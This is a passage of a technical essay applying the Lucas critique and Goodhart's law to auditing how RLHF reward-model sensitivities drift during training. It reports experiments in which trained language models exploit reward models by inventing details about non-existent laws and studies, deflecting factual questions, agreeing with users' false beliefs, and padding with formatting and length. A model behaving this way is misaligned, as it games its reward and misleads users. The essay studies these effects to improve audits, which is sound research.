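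In 1962, Leonid Hurwicz defined "structural" relative to a class of interventions. As *Econometric Causality* (Heckman 2023) summarizes the definition, the parameters of a structural system are invariant to the interventions in that class, but not necessarily to all interventions. The definition doesn't require any particular functional form or estimation method. By this standard, the 0.09 in the consumption example is structural for a reform that doubles the size of income shocks without changing their persistence, but not for one that changes their persistence. A claim that a number is structural is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which interventions leave the number unchanged.

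### Structural and reduced-form estimation

Supply and demand show the difference between the two kinds of estimation. Suppose buyers want $q = 100 - 2p + D$ units at price $p$, and sellers offer $q = 10 + p + S$. $D$ stands for outside influences on buyers, such as their incomes, and $S$ for outside influences on sellers, such as the weather. These two equations are structural, because each describes how one group behaves. Setting demand equal to supply gives

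$$p = 30 + \frac{D-S}{3}, \qquad q = 40 + \frac{D+2S}{3}.$$

These are the reduced forms, which express each outcome in terms of outside influences alone. The 3 in the denominators is the sum of the two slopes, so the reduced-form coefficients mix the behavior of buyers with that of sellers. (Many economists now call any regression "reduced form" if no explicit model stands behind it.)

Now the government levies a 50% sales tax for the first time. Buyers pay $1.5p$ when sellers receive $p$, and the price that sellers receive becomes

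$$p = 22.5 + \frac{D-S}{4}.$$

Both the intercept and the slope have changed, although buyers and sellers behave exactly as before. Expectations play no part in this example. Lucas's examples all depend on expectations, but a reduced form can also change with the regime for other reasons.

Structural estimation recovers the original two equations and solves them again under the new conditions. It needs something that shifts one curve but not the other. If good weather raises $S$ by 3, the price falls by 1 and sales rise by 2, so the demand curve has a slope of −2. Economists call this identification. It assumes that the weather doesn't also affect how much people want to buy, which price and sales data alone cannot confirm.

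In 1953, Jacob Marschak used the example of a new commodity tax to show what structural estimates are useful for and when they are unnecessary. In Heckman's account of the cases, the reduced form is enough if the government has levied the tax before and economists can adjust for other changes since, because they can look up what happened last time. If the government plans to fix the price at 35 and wants to know how buyers will fare, economists need only the demand curve, which shows that buyers will want 30 units. To find the share of a per-unit tax that ends up in the price buyers pay, they need only the ratio of the two slopes, and here the share is one third. Heckman and Urzua (2010), in *Comparing IV With Structural Models*, use the name Marschak's Maxim for the general principle that economists should choose estimators by whether they can answer a well-posed question with minimal assumptions.

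Even the full structure may not be enough to predict the effect of a new policy. The economist can predict the effect of the sales tax because buyers respond to it as they would to a higher price, and past prices have varied. Heckman contrasts this with a government that introduces random taxes into an economy that has never had any. Past data contain nothing comparable, so no model fitted to them can predict the effect. Even for the sales tax, the forecast may depend on prices outside the observed range. Buyers pay 33.75 under the 50% tax, so if past prices never went above 32, the forecast relies on Marschak's assumption that the demand curve stays straight beyond the data.

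### Objections to the critique

Economists who accepted Lucas's argument looked for the parameters that underlie decision rules, chiefly people's preferences and the technology of production. These parameters, often called deep parameters, may also change. Lucas conceded in a footnote that technological change shifts production functions. Heckman reported that by 1999 economic data had yielded few stable structural parameters, and that many economists did not find the estimates credible. Christopher Sims had objected to the "incredible" assumptions that older structural models needed for identification, and preferred models that describe the data with fewer such assumptions.

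Hurwicz's definition gives part of the answer. An economist can compare two tax rules while technology changes, as long as the changes don't depend on which rule the government picks. This answer is less convincing when estimates drift for unknown reasons, because nobody can then tell whether the new rule is one of the causes.

A stronger objection is that the critique also applies to the proposed remedy. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing that Lucas and Thomas Sargent's own strategy for evaluating policy is open to it. This is presumably because people who know the policy rule can change will already have allowed for that possibility. In Lucas's tax-credit calculation, for example, firms that think a credit might come later hold less equipment while there is none, so the gain from switching the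 credit on differs from the gain from introducing such credits to an economy that never expected them.

Structural models can also be wrong. Suppose the people in the consumption example don't plan ahead, and spend 9% of any change in income out of habit. The first regime's data would look the same, so we couldn't use them alone to tell habit from planning. The structural economist would still solve for an interest rate of 5% and predict a response of 0.5 in the second regime, but the naive regression's 0.09 would be correct.

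*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) tests how much structure helps when it is correct. Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models derive an economy's behavior from preferences, technology and the condition that markets clear. Xu trained neural networks on economies simulated with such models. The networks predicted well in familiar conditions, but their errors were up to about 40 times as large after very large shocks. When the training simulations also covered rare states and other policy rules, errors under a changed rule fell by a factor of 10 to 280 in economies where the new rule led to unfamiliar states. Where the new rule kept the economy within a narrower range, errors were already small. These tests provide little evidence about mistaken models, because the structural model also generates the correct answers. Xu lists brittleness to misspecification as a weakness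 of DSGE models, and a simplified, first-order version of the true model did not close the gap.

Other critics think Lucas overstated a sound point. Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, take the critique to say that nobody can estimate how an economy responds to policy while policy is also responding to the economy. They reply that such estimation is hard but possible, and that deriving a model from individual choices doesn't solve the problem. They also blame the overstatement for a long delay in applying engineering methods for controlling uncertain systems. This is a good reply to pessimism about estimation, but it doesn't address the consumption example, where the forecast fails even though the economist estimates the first regime's coefficient perfectly.

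Some economists tried to repair the existing models. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* proposed simulating two of them again to find the effects of different rates of money growth, this time letting expectations respond to the policy rule as theory predicts.

Reduced forms are defended in practice on the ground that most reforms are small, but even a small reform can change the coefficient a lot if $\theta(\lambda)$ is steep at that point, and data from one regime don't reveal its slope. Raising $\rho$ from 0.50 to 0.55 raises the response of consumption only from 0.09 to 0.10, a difference few people would care about, while raising $\rho$ from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the response from 0.33 to 0.50. Lucas also argued that coefficients don't always move slowly. An explicitly temporary income tax surcharge changes the relation between spending and disposable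 income at once, because people know that their income will recover. Economists have found mixed evidence on how large such shifts have been in real economies.

### Goodhart's law

People often mention the Lucas critique together with Goodhart's law, which was originally a similar claim. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The law has since come to mean something narrower. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimization destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four ways this happens.

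- **Regressional:** the proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest proxy values also selects for noise.
- **Extremal:** optimization leads to extreme cases where the usual relationship no longer holds. An instrument may read wind speed correctly up to its design limit and too low beyond it.
- **Causal:** someone acts on the proxy or its causes and breaks its connection to the goal, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything.
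- **Adversarial:** other people have their own goals and exploit the proxy. In the standard story, colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

The Lucas critique can apply where there is no goal or proxy, whereas a Goodhart effect requires both. In the consumption example, nobody is maximizing a proxy, yet the coefficient rises from 0.09 to 0.50. A Goodhart effect can also occur without any change in the coefficient. Suppose a proxy equals the goal plus independent noise, and the goal and the noise are both normally distributed with mean zero and variance one. The average value of the goal is then half the proxy's value, whatever that value is. Cases chosen because the proxy is 4 will average 2 on the goal, rather than the 4 expected by someone who took the proxy at face value, but the fitted coefficient of one half is as accurate there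 as anywhere else.

The Lucas critique overlaps with the causal and adversarial variants of Goodhart's law, where someone's action changes a relation seen in earlier data. The two ideas still call for different measurements. The fall in gold reward that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found shows a proxy diverging from a goal, whereas the Lucas critique applies when an auditor asks whether a list will still add half a point to the reward model's score after training.

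## When a frozen reward model's sensitivities stay the same

An obvious objection to applying the Lucas critique to the auditor's half point is that a frozen reward model doesn't form expectations. Lucas's argument depends on people who do, and who behave differently when the government changes its rule. The reward model's weights stay the same throughout training, so a response that scored 1.3 before the first update still scores 1.3 six hundred steps later.

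The objection is right that the reward function doesn't change. But the half point is an average over responses, and training changes the responses. Each update to the policy (here the language model, not a government's rule) makes high-scoring responses more likely.

### What adapts and what stays fixed

The closest economic parallel is the sales tax, which changed the slope in the price equation even though buyers and sellers behaved as before. In a training run, the reward function corresponds to the demand and supply curves, and the average sensitivity to the slope. The developer sets the regime by choosing a reward model, a penalty $\beta$ and a number of steps.

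Lucas's critique applies less strongly to reward models than to economics. Economists cannot find out what households would spend under an untried tax rule, but an auditor can score any text, including text that no policy has written. If an edit is clean, the difference between the scores before and after it is exactly its effect on that text. The auditor doesn't need a natural experiment, such as good weather that shifts only one of the supply and demand curves. The auditor can also remeasure the average effect at every checkpoint. Finally, training has no announcement effects. Lucas's temporary tax surcharge changed spending at once because people understood it, whereas a lower $\beta$ does nothing until the policy is updated.

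The problem remains for anyone who needs the figure before training, or who reads it afterward without access to the reward model. An auditor can score any text but still not know which texts the trained policy will write. Training favors responses that the audited function scores highly, so the change in responses isn't random. If those responses have unusually large or small individual effects, the average effect changes.

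Whether a sensitivity predicts the trained policy's behavior is a separate question. Reber and colleagues write of their own estimates that it is not clear how a reward model's causal sensitivity carries over to a language model trained on it.

### How fast an average effect drifts

Write $\delta(x,y) = r(x,y(1)) - r(x,y(0))$ for the individual effect of an attribute on one response. The average effect under a policy $\pi$ is

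$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\delta(x,y)].$$

Let $t = 1/\beta$, so that a larger $t$ means more optimization pressure. The optimal policy is then $\pi_t(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)}/Z_t(x)$. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to $t$ gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\log \pi_t(y\mid x) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r\mid x],$$

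because the derivative of $\log Z_t(x)$ is the average score under $\pi_t$. A response becomes more common as long as it scores above the current average for its prompt. Multiplying by $\delta$ and averaging gives the rate of drift:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(\delta, r \mid x)\big].$$

The average effect therefore rises if high-scoring responses to a prompt have larger individual effects than low-scoring ones, and falls if their effects are smaller.

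Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved this identity for any bounded function of the prompt and response. They had undesirable behaviors in mind, but an individual effect is also a function of the prompt and response, so the result covers it. They also give the exact change over a whole run. For one prompt it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\delta] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\delta] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\delta, e^{t\,r})}{Z_t(x)}.$$

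For best-of-N, the change is $N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\delta, U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than $y$. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change which responses are selected.

A sensitivity averaged only over responses that have the feature follows the same rule within a single prompt, with the covariance taken over those responses. Across prompts, it also drifts because it gives more weight to prompts where the feature has become common.

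The identity assumes that the policy reaches the optimum and can adjust its probabilities for each prompt separately. Real networks share weights across prompts, and training usually stops short of the optimum. Wang and colleagues point out that the covariance still matters in that case, because an update that multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta A}$, where $A$ is its score relative to the average, changes the average of any quantity by about $\eta$ times that quantity's covariance with the score. The learning rate and the number of steps then replace $\beta$ in setting the size of the change. Wang and colleagues use this result to forecast how policies respond to edited reward models.

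### Sycophancy as a test of the covariance

The identity is easiest to test on an attribute that a response either has or lacks. Let $p$ be the share of responses to a prompt that have it. Then the covariance between having the attribute and the score is

$$p\,(1-p)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[r\mid W=0]\big).$$

The term in brackets is the naive difference within one prompt. It is the right quantity for predicting whether the attribute will at first become more common, because it includes the reward earned by properties that accompany the attribute. If the reference policy almost always or almost never shows the attribute, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and weak pressure barely changes the attribute's share of responses.

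Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief the user has expressed. They added remarks such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure" to factual questions, or had the user challenge a first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

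On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had a higher average score than the correcting ones. The share was slightly larger for the "Are you sure?" prompts and similar across the reward models. Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-N to a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the prompts where correcting responses had scored higher. The sign of the difference in average score therefore carried over from one model's responses to another's, which is mildly encouraging for audits.

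The test has two weaknesses. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions to support the user may also have made the responses warmer or more assertive, so part of the gap may be a preference for style. The test also relies on best-of-N, which applies weak optimization pressure. In a separate comparison, Shapira and colleagues found more sycophancy in a public checkpoint trained with reinforcement learning than in the model it started from, but that checkpoint's training did not use the reward models they had measured, so it is weaker evidence for the theory.

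Under stronger optimization pressure, the direction can reverse. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a construction. As a numerical example, suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 3. The reference policy agrees half the time. Among its responses, agreeing ones score 0.97 points higher than corrections on average.

| | Reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
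|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that agree | 50% | 70% | 60% | 3% |

Agreement first becomes more common and then almost disappears, because the rare excellent corrections eventually outweigh everything else. An average effect can reverse in the same way. Its covariance with the score on the reference policy's responses gives only the direction in which it first moves.

### Lists and headers

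Suppose a list adds 1.0 points to a response without headers but only 0.2 to a response with them. If a share $h$ of responses have headers, the average effect of a list is

$$1.0\,(1-h) + 0.2\,h = 1 - 0.8h.$$

The average is 0.84 when 20% of responses have headers. If training raises that share to 90%, the average falls to 0.28, even though each text's score stays the same.

To see how optimization could produce that shift, suppose the reward model gives a score of 0 to a response with neither a list nor headers, 1.0 to one with only a list, 2.4 to one with only headers, and 2.6 to one with both. In the reference policy, half of the responses with headers have a list, and so do half of those without headers.

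| | Reference policy | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with headers | 20% | 40% | 62% | 90% | 99.5% |
| Responses with a list | 50% | 58% | 62% | 63% | 69% |
| Average effect of a list | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The covariance identity gives the initial slope. Under the reference policy, responses with headers score 2.5 on average and those without score 0.5, so the share with headers grows at $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 2.0 = 0.32$ per unit of $1/\beta$. The average effect of a list changes at $-0.8$ times that rate, or $-0.256$. Extending this line to $\beta = 0.5$ predicts an average effect of 0.33, fairly close to the true 0.28. Extending it to $\beta = 0.25$ predicts $-0.18$, which is impossible because a list never lowers a score in this example.

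Training also creates a difference between averages that started out equal. In the reference policy, the average effect of a list on reward is 0.84, whether measured by deleting existing lists or by adding missing ones. At $\beta = 0.5$, deletion gives 0.31 and addition gives 0.23, and both numbers are correct. They differ because lists, which were unrelated to headers at the start, are now more common where headers are missing. The optimal policy uses them more often there because they raise the reward more.

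The sign can also change. Suppose a list raises the reward by 0.5 points in responses without headers and lowers it by 0.3 points in responses with them, perhaps because the reward model penalizes clutter. If a fraction $h$ of responses have headers, the average effect is $0.5 - 0.8h$, which changes sign at $h = 62.5\%$. The effect is 0.34 for a reference policy that uses headers in 20% of responses and $-0.22$ for a trained policy that uses them in 90%. An auditor with 10,000 responses from the reference policy would report 0.34 with a standard error of about 0.003, and would be wrong about the sign for the trained policy.

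The formatting deletions by Wang and colleagues suggest that a real reward model has an interaction of this kind. The effect they measured for list markers on reward fell during training, as expected from this example. If two features instead reinforced each other, the average effect of each would rise as the other became more common.

### Equal effects or an unchanged mix

The average effect stays the same if the reward function doesn't change, the attribute keeps its meaning, and either all individual effects are equal or the mix of responses stays the same. To justify expecting this before training, an auditor also needs audit responses that overlap with the later ones.

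For a feature's average effect on reward to stay the same, its individual effects only have to be equal within each prompt, as long as the prompts stay the same. For example, using a list might add a full point to the reward on how-to questions and nothing on yes-or-no questions. Training doesn't change how often users ask each kind, so the average stays the same. The measured average no longer applies if the developer later trains or deploys the policy on a different set of prompts.

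An attribute has equal effects within a prompt if it adds the same amount whatever else the response contains. Whether it does depends on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose a list always adds half a point to the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the list raises a response's chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 62% if the response was tied with its rival, but only from 88% to 92% if it was already two points ahead. An audit's results can therefore drift when reported as win rates, even if they would stay the same in points.

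The average sensitivity can also stay the same when the policy changes a great deal, provided that the properties on which the effect depends stay as common as before. For example, if the effect of a list on reward depends only on whether the response has headers, changes in topic, tone or length don't alter the average as long as the share of responses with headers stays the same.

The tests that Reber and colleagues ran on RATE, their double-rewrite method, don't show whether real reward models meet this condition. They made length more correlated with sentiment, and helpfulness with complexity, but kept each attribute on half the texts, which holds the average effect flat even if the two attributes interact strongly. For example, with lists and headers each on half the responses, the average effect of a list stays at 0.6 as the correlation goes from none to perfect. Meanwhile, the effect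 on responses that have a list falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the effect on those without one rises from 0.6 to 1.0. To show drift in the average effect, Reber and colleagues would have had to make one attribute more common, as training does.

### Overlap between audit and later responses

If individual effects differ, an auditor can still correct for a change in the mix by reweighting. Each audited response gets the weight

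$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{audit}}(y\mid x)},$$

and the weighted average of $\delta$ over the audit responses estimates the average effect under the new policy. Statisticians call this importance sampling. When the new policy is the optimal one and the audit responses come from the reference policy, the weights are proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ within each prompt, so the auditor can calculate them before any training takes place.

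Reweighting wastes data when a few responses carry most of the weight. The effective sample size measures the loss:

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{audit}}}[w^2].$$

The effective sample size ranges from one, when a single response has all the weight, to $n$, when all responses have equal weight. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) shows that $\rho$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\mathrm{KL}$ is the KL divergence of the new policy from the audit distribution, so the effective share of the sample is at most $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$.

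The usual share may be much smaller. The log-probability of a long response is a sum over hundreds of tokens, so it is reasonable to suppose that the log-weights are roughly normal. Let $\log w$ have variance $s^2$ over the audit responses. The weights must average one, so the mean of $\log w$ has to be $-s^2/2$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = e^{-s^2 + 2s^2} = e^{s^2}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}[w\log w] = \frac{s^2}{2}.$$

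It follows that $\rho = e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, and the effective share is $e^{-2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For 10,000 audited responses, the effective sample sizes are:

| KL divergence (nats) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal log-weights | 3,679 | 1,353 | 183 | 25 | 1.2 |
| Upper limit for any weights | 6,065 | 3,679 | 1,353 | 498 | 111 |

The auditor still has the equivalent of about 1,350 responses at one nat, but only about one at 4.5 nats. For an effect that must lie between $-1$ and 1, Agapiou and colleagues' bound on the root mean squared error is 0.05 at one nat and 1.8 at 4.5 nats, which is too large to be useful.

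The shape of the weights matters as much as the divergence. A policy that kept only the 20% of responses with headers, in their old proportions, would be 1.6 nats from the reference policy and have an effective share of 20%, the upper limit at that divergence. Best-of-256 is about 4.5 nats away. Its weights are $N U^{N-1}$, so $\rho = N^2/(2N-1)$, and 10,000 responses count as 78, compared with 1.2 for normal log-weights at the same divergence.

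Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove a lower requirement: in a fairly general setting, about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples are necessary and sufficient, which is only 90 at 4.5 nats. But this threshold is sharp only when the log-weights cluster closely around their average under the new policy. If the log-weights are normal, their standard deviation at 4.5 nats is 3, so a weight one standard deviation from the median is about 20 times larger or smaller than the median. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes the disagreement to the fact that the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the weights, which dampens the influence of rare, large ones. It gives an example where the KL divergence is finite but the mean squared error is infinite.

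A low effective sample size is also easy to miss. At 4.5 nats, an auditor who computes it from the weights of 10,000 sampled responses will typically get a few dozen rather than 1.2, because the sample is too small to contain the responses with the largest weights.

Reweighting cannot help with kinds of response that the audit never sampled. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that an optimized policy may favor outputs that were rare or absent in the original preference data. That warning is about the quality of the reward model's scores, but an auditor whose sample lacks those outputs also has nothing to reweight.

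Fitting a formula for the individual effect and applying it to later responses doesn't avoid the problem either. The formula's average error under the new policy can be up to $\sqrt{\rho}$ times its root mean squared error on the audit responses. With normal log-weights, that factor is 2.7 at one nat and 90 at 4.5 nats. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata et al., 2026) similarly argues that a reward model's small prediction error under the reference distribution does not ensure a good policy, because the exponential weighting can magnify errors where the reward is high.

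An auditor can reduce the overlap needed in two ways. One is to write the missing texts, since the reward model can score any text, though the auditor must guess what to write. The other is to assume that the effect depends on only a few properties. If headers alone determine how much a list changes the reward, the later responses only have to resemble the audit responses in their headers. When the share of responses with headers rises from 20% to 90%, the weights are then 4.5 and 0.125, and 10,000 audit responses count as about 2,460, however much the wording has changed. This assumption plays the same role as economic theory in the consumption example, and the auditor can only partly check it against the audit data.

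### An attribute that keeps its meaning

An average effect also depends on what the detector counts as the attribute, or on what the rewriter changes when instructed to alter it. The detector or rewriter can behave differently on new text even if the auditor uses the same program or instruction.

Reber and colleagues ran into this problem with sentiment. One response in their data, which had no clear sentiment, answered a question about folding clothes by asking whether the user wanted them the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, it asked whether the user was folding clothes so that they were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". The reward model can score that sentence, but the difference in scores no longer measures anything people would call sentiment. They read samples to catch such cases and used only datasets where the attribute made sense throughout.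 However, a trained policy might start writing such responses after the auditor has checked the samples.

The size of an edit can also change. Responses from the starting policies in Wang and colleagues' experiments had about 15.5 list markers on average. Deleting the list from such a response is a much bigger change than deleting a list of three items. Measuring the change in reward per marker corrects for this only if each marker adds the same reward, and their results on formatting suggest that later markers add less. An instruction to make an answer longer has the same problem, since a rewriter may add two sentences to a short answer and two paragraphs to a long one.

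Optimization can also change which other features usually accompany an attribute. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues trained policies against a reward model that favored confident specifics and did not check facts. The policies learned to invent details about things that don't exist, and did so on 97 to 100% of test questions. A detector for confident specifics would presumably still find the attribute in these answers. But a rewriter that removes the confidence from an invented answer might also remove the invention, and the measured effect would then reflect both changes.

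The risk is greater if the developer uses the detector in training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief, which requires detecting agreement. They warn that people often express a stance implicitly, that any practical detector will be noisy and sensitive to new text, and that a policy trained against it may exploit its errors. Responses that agree in ways the detector misses would then become more common, and an auditor using the same detector would count them as not agreeing.

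### An unchanged reward function

All of this assumes that the reward function stays frozen, including any processing of the scores before they are used. GRPO, a common training method, subtracts the average score for a prompt's responses from each response's score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores in the group. If the policy's responses become more alike and that standard deviation halves, a half-point difference has twice as much influence on training as before, even though the reward model's sensitivity in points hasn't changed.

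Developers also have good reason to replace the reward model itself. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses generally stops being the best fit as the policy moves away from them, even with unlimited training data. Retraining on newer responses addresses this, but it can change the score difference between two fixed texts, so even the individual effect is no longer constant.

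## How sensitivities changed in a training experiment

The covariance formula gives the direction of drift at the start of training, but measuring how far real sensitivities move requires training runs. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues used terms from the economics of regulation to study where an overoptimized policy's extra reward comes from. They trained policies against two frozen reward models and compared what each model rewarded before and after training. Some of their early measurements predicted the trained policies well, but others changed sign.

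### The testbed

Wang and colleagues made the starting policies by fine-tuning two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, on the same 100,000 conversations. They trained reward models from the same two families on a single pool of comparisons. With 20,000 comparisons each, the Qwen reward model picked the better response in 86.6% of new pairs and the Llama one in 79.7%. They then trained the Qwen reward model on only 3,000 comparisons so that a difference in accuracy would not be mistaken for a difference in preferences. The two reward models used for reinforcement learning were both 79.8% accurate.

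The gold reward is the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.1. Both are from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) series, for which people and language models together curated 26 million comparisons. The gold reward also labeled the pool that the smaller reward models were trained on. All scores are in standard deviations of the scores of the reference policies' responses.

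Wang and colleagues trained each policy against each reward model three times, for 600 steps at $\beta = 0.005$. They also ran best-of-N with N up to 256, which reaches at most about 4.5 nats from the reference policy. Reinforcement learning moved the Qwen policies 112 to 119 nats from their reference policies and the Llama policies 179 to 261 nats. At 112 nats, the effective share of a reweighted audit sample is at most $e^{-112}$, so reweighting an audit of the reference policy could not make it fit the trained one.

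The rent of a response is the part of its reward that the gold reward does not back:

$$\rho(x,y) = z_p(x,y) - z_g(x,y),$$

where $z_p$ is the score from the reward model in training and $z_g$ is the gold reward. The capture index compares how much each has risen since the start:

$$\mathrm{CI} = 1 - \frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p}.$$

If the reward model's score rises by 2 and the gold reward rises by 1.2, the index is 0.4, so 40% of the gain in the model's score is rent. An index above 1 means the gold reward fell.

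In one run with Qwen as both policy and reward model, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. The gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so nearly all the later gain was rent. At the end of training, the average index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen policies and 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama policies. The Qwen result repeated when Wang and colleagues trained three more policies in the same way for their later forecasting study. Rent was between 0.68 and 0.71 standard deviations in all six.

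### Formatting and length

To find out what the rent consisted of, Wang and colleagues applied their deletion rules to responses from different stages of training. The rent share of a feature is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{drop in } z_p - \text{drop in } z_g]}{\text{average rent gained since the start}},$$

where the drops come from deleting the feature. With Qwen on both sides, the share for formatting was −0.20 at step 100 and 0.35 at step 600. Early on, deleting the formatting cost more gold reward than it cost in the reward model's score. By the end it was the other way round.

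The reward model and the gold reward stayed the same during those 500 steps. The denominator was positive at both points, so it can't explain the change of sign. More common formatting alone can't explain it either, because that would have widened the gap between the two drops without reversing it. The average effects must therefore have changed because the responses changed.

However, a rent share depends on both the reward model's sensitivity to formatting and the gold reward's, so a change in either could have caused the reversal. The reward model's sensitivity may have risen. Or the gold reward may have given less and less credit for headings and lists as the policy added more of them, while the reward model's sensitivity fell more slowly or not at all. An auditor's early measurement of the reward model would be out of date only if the reward model's own sensitivity had changed.

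Under best-of-N, formatting accounted for none of the rent even at N = 256, presumably because selection adds no new kinds of response. An auditor who used best-of-N as a low-compute preview of training would have missed the largest single source of rent that the deletion rules later found. The formatting result was also specific to one reward model. Formatting accounted for 8% of the rent when the Llama policy trained against the Qwen reward model, and at most 4% under the Llama reward model, where lists of external resources accounted for about 5%.

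Sensitivity to length followed a similar pattern. On the reference policies' responses, the reward models' scores and the gold reward rose with length at nearly the same rate, so an early audit would have found almost no rent in length. During training, the three runs of each pair produced responses of different lengths to the same prompt, and Wang and colleagues used those differences to estimate the slopes again. In every pair, the reward model's score rose faster with length than the gold reward did, and length accounted for 14 to 30% of the rent. The comparison on reference responses was therefore a poor guide to later responses, though the slopes are correlational and overlap with formatting, so they don't show that extra words earned the reward.

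### Invented details and unanswered questions

The training prompts rarely had a false premise, so Wang and colleagues wrote separate tests. One covered 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, with questions such as what the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014" provides. To answer honestly, the model would have to say that it can't verify the item. Another test had 300 factual questions, posed with and without a hint from the user that a wrong answer was right. The table gives the results before training and after step 600.

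| Policy | Trained against | Invents details | Leaves factual questions unanswered | Shift toward a suggested wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | (reference policy) | 83% | 10% | 57 points |
| Llama | (reference policy) | 95% | 21% | 64 points |
| Qwen | Qwen reward model | 97% | 10% | 49 points |
| Llama | Qwen reward model | 100% | 10% | 67 points |
| Qwen | Llama reward model | 17% | 67% | 52 points |
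| Llama | Llama reward model | 30% | 98% | 60 points |

The results for the Qwen reward model matched what an early audit would suggest. On the reference policies' responses, the model scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty, and the policies trained against it invented details in 97% and 100% of cases. The match is less impressive than those rates suggest, because the policies already invented details in 83% and 95% of cases before training.

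The early sensitivity figures for the Llama reward model were misleading. On the Qwen reference policy's responses, it scored invention and honest uncertainty the same. After training, it scored invention 0.47 to 0.59 lower than honest uncertainty, and the Qwen policy had mostly stopped inventing. On the Llama reference policy's responses, it initially scored invention 0.56 higher than honest uncertainty, yet that policy's invention rate fell from 95% to 30%.

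The policies learned to deflect instead. When asked a factual question, they typically explained how to look up the answer. The early comparison was between inventing an answer and admitting uncertainty, but deflecting apparently scored higher than both, much as the long response C overtook the list in the three-response example. The policies were also less useful on questions that do have answers. The Llama policy answered 35% of these correctly before training and 2% after.

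None of this shows that the reward model's individual effects changed. Wang and colleagues measured a naive difference between responses that invented details and other responses that didn't. After training, the second group consisted largely of deflections, so the figure probably moved because the comparison group changed. The +0.56 also rests on very few responses, since a policy that invents details in 95% of 300 cases leaves at most about 15 responses without them. Each run kept only its last checkpoint, so we can't tell when the change happened.

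Sycophancy gives better evidence for early measurements. Responses that followed a user's wrong suggestion scored between 0.21 standard deviations lower and 0.18 higher than responses that didn't, so neither reward model rewarded agreement much. Their gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 lower, so sycophancy had high rent, but training responds to the reward and not to rent. The shift toward wrong suggestions stayed within 9 points of its starting value in every pair, as the covariance identity would predict for an attribute with so little difference in score.

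Sycophancy is still a fairly easy test to pass. The training prompts offered few chances to agree with a false belief, and the Llama policy under the Llama reward model answered so few questions that its 60 points are very uncertain. Wang and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy would grow under a reward model that scored agreement higher, but neither of their reward models did.

Reward models' preference for their own model family was also stable. They gave responses from their own family 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations more rent than reward models from other families did, and this difference barely changed between N = 1 and N = 256. It was 0.13 after 4 nats of reinforcement learning. Training can change a policy's formatting but not its family, so it has no direct way to obtain this extra rent.

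### Audits inside the training loop

Wang and colleagues also used the word "audit" for something that happens during training. With probability $p$, the training system checks a response against the gold reward and replaces its score with

$$R = z_g - F\cdot\max(0,\ \rho - \tau).$$

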